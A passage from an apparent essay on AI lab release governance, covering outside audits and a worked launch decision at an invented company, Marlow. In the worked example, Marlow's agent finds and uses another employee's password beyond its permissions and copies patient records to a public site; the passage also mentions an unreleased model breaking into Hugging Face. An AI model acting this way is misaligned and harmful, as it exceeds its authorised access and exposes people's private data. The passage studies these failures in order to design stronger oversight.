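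Confidentiality is an obstacle to outside checks, because evidence about how a lab controls a model may also show rivals how to build one. Assessors can still sometimes publish enough to support their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November concerned the pace of research, which is probably more valuable to competitors than most safety findings.

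Each additional assessor also gives attackers another way to reach a lab's sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. Letting assessors work on a lab's own premises and computers reduces this risk. The assigning body could also refuse to list any team that fails a security test, even if that temporarily worsens the shortage of assessors.

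A thorough assessment can take longer than a company is willing to delay a launch. Apollo's pilot will last four months, while the invented team in the first section was arguing over two weeks. Embedded assessors can start during training, so they don't have to learn everything about a model in the final days. Most back-checks could happen after launch and count towards the next decision, as long as somebody checks the most important claims beforehand. If the assessors still need two more weeks, the lab should usually wait, because an assessment will not stop a dangerous release if the lab always puts its schedule first.

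### When a weak audit makes things worse

A weak audit could do more harm than no audit if it changed how staff see a release. They might ask what the auditor requires and how little they can do to satisfy it, instead of asking who might get hurt. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments, a weak fine had this kind of effect on managers deciding how much to pollute.

California's fine could be too small to make up for such a shift. In the invented release decision, waiting two weeks cost $50 million, so even a guaranteed $1 million fine would make little difference. The EU's maximum fine is far larger. At 3% of annual turnover, it would be about $800 million for OpenAI if the company earned $6.7 billion every quarter. A company that cared only about money would then wait if it thought releasing early carried more than about a 1 in 16 chance of the full fine.

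A simple model shows how much damage the shift in attention would have to do. Suppose a lab's staff catch 60% of serious problems without an audit, and that a weak audit catches 20% of the problems they miss. If the staff stay equally careful, the lab and the auditor together catch 68%:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the staff become less careful and catch only 45%, the total falls to 56%, below the original 60%. The weak audit does net harm whenever the staff's own rate drops below 50%. A strong audit that caught 70% of what the staff missed would beat the original 60% even if the staff stopped looking. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how staff at AI labs respond to an audit.

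The evidence that outside checks would make AI labs less careful is weak, because it comes mainly from the 1999 experiments, which have not been replicated, and the day-care study, whose results are ambiguous. The factory managers and parents in those studies also faced small penalties for their own behaviour, whereas an outside assessor may notice a danger that nobody at the AI company has seen. In that case, even a limited audit could help.

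False reassurance from outside assessments may be the more serious danger. Before the Challenger launch, senior officials relied on reviews that had not mentioned the O-rings. An executive could similarly read that "independent assessors found no major problems" and not realise that the assessors had looked at only one training run. Each assessment should state on its first page what the assessors did not examine, and the people approving a release should have to decide whether those omissions matter.

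Labs could test how stronger audits affect staff attention by introducing them to product teams in random order, much as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Outsiders could then compare the minutes of launch meetings from before and after. If the later minutes showed staff discussing the auditor's approval more and people who might get hurt less, the audit would be changing the frame as Tenbrunsel and Messick described. The outsiders should also count the problems that staff found for themselves, because people may write better minutes once they know somebody will read them.

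## A release decision worked through inside a lab

Even with strong outside checks, a lab's own staff make most of the choices in the last days before a launch. This section uses an invented company, Marlow, with invented figures, to show how staff can lose sight of a harm in those days and what a stricter procedure would change.

### The usual meeting

Marlow has built an AI agent that does office work for hours at a time inside a customer's computer systems. On a Monday, the company learns that its closest rival will launch a similar agent on Wednesday of the following week. Marlow plans to launch its own one day earlier.

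The agent completes 93% of the tasks in Marlow's launch tests, up from 88% for the previous model. Most of those tasks take a few minutes. Two testers have been giving it jobs that take over four hours and require permissions it doesn't have. In 3 of 12 sessions, it searched files until it found another employee's password, then used the password to continue. In one of those sessions, on a mock-up of a medical clinic's network, it also copied patient records to a public file-sharing site because the clinic's own server was full.

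The launch tests don't detect when an agent takes passwords without permission, because they record only whether it finishes the task. Such an agent may even score higher.

The testers write that the agent "used a nurse's password to open patient records and copied them to a public site". Their manager has nine findings to summarise and shortens this one to "occasional over-persistence in long sessions". The launch coordinator enters it on the form as "known issue, monitor after launch" and marks safety green because the agent has passed every required test.

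The launch form is last on that afternoon's agenda, after the rival's launch, the revenue forecast, computing capacity and the press plan. The forecast puts the cost of delay at $20 million a week. The team reaches the form after 50 minutes, and one tester says the long sessions worry her. The head of product asks whether the agent has failed a launch test, and it hasn't. He asks whether she can show that the problem would occur at a real customer, and after 12 sessions she can't. The chair asks whether over-persistence is a "blocker". Nobody says it is, and the team approves the launch.

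The manager's summary, written before the meeting, left out the patients and described the agent's temperament instead of what it did. Most people in the room never learned that patients were involved, so they could not have lost sight of them. The manager had read the full account and is the most likely case of ethical fading. The tester saw the harm clearly, but the head of product made her prove the danger, and the team overruled her. Thiokol's engineers faced much the same demand for proof before the Challenger launch.

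### Rules fixed before the race

In the rerun, Marlow's board fixed the rules in January, before anyone knew the launch date. It set a pass mark for each launch test and required at least ten working days of testing on the final version. It also decided that testing would continue for five more working days if the agent did something serious that nobody had authorised and that no launch test covered.

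Marlow needs the rule for surprises because this agent would have qualified for release on the pass marks alone. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such gaps can arise. It prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure may not meet the criteria.

The leading labs differ on fixed tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies partly on performance levels that the company sets before testing, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that such tests can miss emerging risks or be too cautious. Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite.

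Flexibility would let Marlow respond to a behaviour that nobody predicted, but it would also let a hurried team decide that the behaviour didn't matter. A fixed response to unexpected findings works without anyone having to foresee the password searches in January, and it stops anyone from arguing away the extra five days in the week of the launch.

The testers use those days to run 28 more long sessions. The agent misuses a password in 3 of them, bringing the total to 6 out of 40, or 15%. The original result of 3 out of 12 was compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%. With all 40 sessions, the range is about 6% to 30%, so the head of product can no longer dismiss the finding as a fluke.

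### The panel writes first

On the morning of the second Monday, a five-person safety panel meets. No member's bonus depends on the launch. They read the testers' original notes and question both testers, but their file contains no launch date or revenue forecast. They have all seen news of the rival's plans, so they can't be completely impartial, but they can at least assess the danger before anyone tells them what the company might lose by being cautious.

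Each member privately writes down an estimate of the chance that a general release would expose somebody's private records within two weeks. The estimates run from 60% to 95%, with a median of 80%. After discussing them, the panel records that Marlow should not release the agent generally until the agent can use only passwords a customer has given it.

The members see the commercial case only after that. They may revise their estimates, but the original and revised numbers both stay on file, with a reason for any change. A revenue forecast contains no information about whether the agent will take a password. If the middle estimate fell from 80% to 50% after the members read the forecast, and they had learned nothing new about the agent, the forecast would be the likely cause. At every launch, Marlow therefore gets a rough measure of how much commercial pressure sways its panel.

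Parts of this already exist, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and collect criticism of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether to approve the report. The policy does not require Anthropic to withhold information about launch dates or revenue from those experts.

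### Who could get hurt, and how

The release memo opens with a paragraph by someone outside the launch team:

"Patients of clinics that use the agent could find their diagnoses on a public website. This can happen when the agent lacks permission for a task, finds a staff member's password and uses it. The clinic might then blame that staff member for the leak."

The testers' own description appears underneath, so approvers can see whether the summary has softened it. Writing out the sequence of events also draws attention to the nurse who might lose her job, whom even the testers had not mentioned.

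A lab's safety framework may not require such a paragraph. OpenAI's governance framework deals with severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and a leak at one clinic would be far less severe. Anthropic's risk reports must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but they concern catastrophes and appear every three to six months, not with each release. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Marlow's memo has to cover smaller harms as well and be ready for every launch.

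### Three options side by side

The team then compares releasing the agent the next day, waiting two weeks, and giving limited access to 50 companies that agree to keep personal records off the systems the agent uses.

To estimate the harm, the panel assumes that in its first two weeks a general release would lead to 100,000 long sessions on systems that hold personal records. About 1 in 50 of these, or 2,000, would run into a missing permission. If the agent misused a password in 15% of those, there would be 300 cases of misuse. One of the six cases in testing led to a leak, so the panel expects about 50 leaks. At 2,000 people per leak, these would expose the records of 100,000 people.

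The engineers have an early version of a fix, and with it the agent misused a password in only 1 of 40 sessions.

| First two weeks of each option | Release tomorrow | Release in two weeks, with the fix | Limited access from tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost through delay | None | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cases of password misuse | 300 | 50 | 3 |
| People whose records leak | 100,000 | 17,000 | Close to none |
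| What Marlow learns before general release | Nothing more | Results of further tests | Results of further tests and of real use |

These numbers are rough. The range of 6% to 30% for password misuse alone means that between about 40,000 and 200,000 people could be affected, and the leak rate depends on a single session. The fix is also unproven. If it had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 6 out of 40 and 1 out of 40 about one time in nine. The team can still see that releasing tomorrow is probably the most dangerous option and that the fix needs more testing. Limited access would not remove the risk of a later general release, but it would give Marlow more evidence for that decision and cost $10 million less than waiting.

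Limited use has revealed hidden problems before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

But limited access can also go wrong. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's newer monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Marlow would need similar monitoring and someone on duty with the authority to switch the agent off.

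### Objections and overrides

The testers put their objection in writing: "Monitoring after launch will detect a leak only once the records are public." The launch team has to answer in writing before the decision. It can change the plan, give evidence that the testers are wrong, or admit the risk and explain why Marlow should take it. A reply like "We take this seriously and will monitor closely" does none of these. The testers record whether the answer addresses their objection, and any unresolved objection goes to the board with the decision.

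OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes a similar step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI says it is still working towards cases of that standard.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu (卜) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. After a team writes its case for a training run, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run also answers for the case in performance reviews.

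These guidelines cover training runs, but a lab could use the same steps for releases. OpenAI has a colleague write the dissent. Marlow's one change is to rely on the two testers instead, because people who really disagree seem to provoke more original thinking than an appointed critic.

Anthropic's policy sends internal criticism of a risk report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes it hard for any of them to claim afterwards that they never saw an objection. But a tester who finds a problem nine days before a launch may have missed the last report and have to wait months for the next.

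If Marlow's chief executive rejects the panel's finding, she has to sign a one-page override in her own name. It records what the panel recommended, who could get hurt, why she is going ahead and what would make her reverse the decision. OpenAI's governance framework similarly requires the company, when it accepts a risk, to document why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Marlow's override might state that the company will withdraw the agent after the first confirmed use of a password that a customer did not provide. The board's secretary receives a copy automatically, so the chief executive doesn't have to decide whether to pass it on.

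When only one person signs, nobody can assume that someone else is responsible. But Rees and colleagues cite research by Kennedy and Anderson suggesting that power may blind people to unethical practices, and the signer will usually be the most powerful person involved. A veto for the head of safety would protect patients better, because a signed override only records that the panel was overruled.

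OpenAI's training guidelines include such vetoes, but its April 2025 framework leaves final release decisions to the company's leaders. That may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### When somebody mentions the rival

At the final meeting, the head of product argues that waiting is pointless because the rival's agent will take passwords too. Under Marlow's rules, anyone who cites a rival's behaviour to justify accepting a harm must provide evidence and estimate how much harm Marlow's own release would add.

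Marlow's testers have already tried the rival's current agent, which misused a password in 2 of 40 sessions, or 5%. The sales team thinks that 60% of Marlow's customers would use the rival's new agent during a two-week delay. If that agent behaves like the current one, the number of people whose records would leak anyway is

100,000 × 0.6 × (5% ÷ 15%) = 20,000.

Marlow's release would therefore add about 80,000. The rival's new agent might be worse than its current one, but even if it misused passwords as often as Marlow's, the release would add 40,000. The head of product would be completely right only if every customer switched to an agent at least as bad as Marlow's.

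Anthropic's policy requires similar work when the company relies on such an argument. It must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its view of the risk, and set out the benefits of going ahead. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But these requirements apply only if Anthropic has concluded that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, whereas Marlow's rule applies as soon as somebody makes the argument in a meeting. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a lab that judged the overall risk to be low could let its rivals influence a decision without doing any of this work.

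Rivals do not always do what a lab expects, either. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices for Astra in August, while Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had commercial reasons not to slow down.

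Marlow's chief executive chooses limited access. The rival launches to everyone on Wednesday, and Marlow expects to lose $30 million in sales. If the testers had found no misuse in several hundred long sessions, the same procedure would probably have led to a general release on Tuesday.

### What each step can fix

The table rates the evidence for each step, based on the research on remedies in earlier sections. The costs are estimates for Marlow and exclude sales lost through delay.

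| Step | Mechanism it addresses | Evidence | Cost | How it could decay | Helps most when the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed early | Standards that slip under pressure | Weak for honesty, though longer testing gives more data | 10 staff-days | Staff label every surprise a "known issue" | Unnoticed or outweighed |
| Panel writes first | Business frame | Indirect, from pollution audits and independent double checks | 10 staff-days | Members learn which answer managers want | Unnoticed or wrongly outweighed |
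| Naming who could get hurt | Euphemism | Weak | 3 staff-days | Writers copy the paragraph from the last memo | Unnoticed |
| Options side by side | Judging one plan in isolation | Good for consumer choices, less clear for ethics | 3 staff-days | The team invents poor alternatives | Unnoticed or wrongly outweighed |
| Written answers | Divided responsibility | Weak and indirect | 2 staff-days | Stock replies | Unnoticed or overruled |
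| Signed override | Responsibility that nobody feels | Weak | 1 staff-day | Signing becomes routine | Overruled, if the board will act |
| Evidence about rivals | Strategic racing and excuses for it | No direct test | 5 staff-days | The team tests only the most careless rival | Outweighed |

The procedure takes 34 staff-days, which costs about $68,000 at $2,000 a day. The delay it sometimes causes matters more than the expense, so managers under pressure are more likely to rush the steps than to abolish them.

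If nobody has noticed a harm, almost any step that puts the testers' account in front of the approvers could help. If executives have weighed the harm and still prefer to launch, describing the patients again will change little, but they may reconsider if the panel's estimate or the figures on the rival show that they misjudged it. An executive who has the numbers right and still wants to launch can overrule everyone, and then only taking the objection to the board would help. If the board also wants to race, Marlow's procedure can't stop the launch, and only an outside rule could.

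A lab that filled in every form without thinking could still pass an audit of its paperwork. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year, for example, assesses whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Marlow's reviewers therefore also pick a recent launch and, without warning, question the people who approved it about who could have been hurt and which objection came closest to changing their minds.

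### Why a lab can't learn from its own releases

Marlow could try to find out whether the procedure works by using it for some releases and not for others, but it will never have enough releases. To compare two equal groups, researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²,

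where *d* is Cohen's d, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number. The last column below assumes that Marlow makes six releases a year and uses the new procedure for half of them.

| Effect size (d) | Number needed in each group | Years of releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 131 |
| 0.086 | About 2,100 | About 700 |

Huber and colleagues found the smallest of these, the average effect of competition on moral behaviour. A lab that adopts the procedure and then has three good launches in a row has learned almost nothing about whether it works.

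### Testing the memo on staff

Marlow has hundreds of employees and can randomly assign them to read different versions of a mock release memo. In the simplest design, 128 people read about an invented model. Half get a memo in the usual style, with revenue at the top and "over-persistence" on the launch form. The other half get the new style, with the patients on the first page and three options side by side. Both versions must contain the same facts, so the usual one includes the testers' full account in an appendix. Without it, a difference between the groups could be due to missing information rather than the memo's style.

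Marlow could also vary the competition by telling half the readers of each memo that a rival will launch in nine days and the other half that no rival is close. Kern and Chugh used a similar design with four groups to study loss frames and time pressure. A mock memo could also test the effect of words such as "opponent" and "winning", which Rees and colleagues propose studying.

To test whether the new memo helps more when a rival is close, Marlow has to compare two differences, each with its own random error. That takes four times as many people as detecting a single difference of the same size, or about 500 people for an effect of 0.5. Kern and Chugh had 93 when they tested a version of this question, which helps explain why their result was so fragile. A single lab may have to run the experiment jointly with others.

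Before their main experiments, Kern and Chugh had 37 other people rate how ethical each choice was, and hiring the consultant was rated less ethical than not hiring one. Marlow needs the same check. If staff outside the experiment see nothing wrong with an immediate release, the results will measure caution about products rather than ethics.

### Measuring what people noticed

Participants choose one of the three options, then list what they considered, starting with the most important. Later, without warning, they answer a question about who the agent could hurt. Finally, they read one sentence about the patients and can then change their choice.

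Two invented sets of results for the usual memo show how these questions could distinguish a harm people missed from one they accepted.

| | Harm mostly unnoticed | Harm mostly outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose general release at first | 70% | 70% |
| List the patients among their considerations | 20% | 75% |
| Still choose general release after reading the sentence | 45% | 67% |

The first choices are identical in both columns. In the left-hand column, few people thought of the patients, and many changed their minds once somebody mentioned them. In the right-hand column, most people had the patients in mind and wanted to release anyway.

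Some participants will change their answer only because the extra sentence hints at what the researchers want. To allow for this, Marlow could compare participants who had already listed the patients with those who hadn't. Both groups get the same hint, so if those who hadn't listed the patients switch much more often, the hint probably isn't the whole explanation.

A mock memo can't reproduce the pressure of a bonus, a career or an angry chief executive, so it is weak evidence of whether people would be overruled. Drills could test that part of the procedure. Outside researchers would give a tester a realistic but invented finding during a practice launch, then check how much of it reached the people approving the release. Staff would know that drills take place, but not when.

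Marlow can also trace harms through the files of its real releases. Suppose its testers described 40 possible harms across eight launches, and only 14 reached a final memo with the people at risk still named. Some of the other 26 may have been trivial, or the engineers may have fixed them. A reviewer should pick ten of the 26 at random and ask the person who shortened or removed each description why they did it. If that person can't remember that anyone was at risk, Marlow's procedure needs work at that step.
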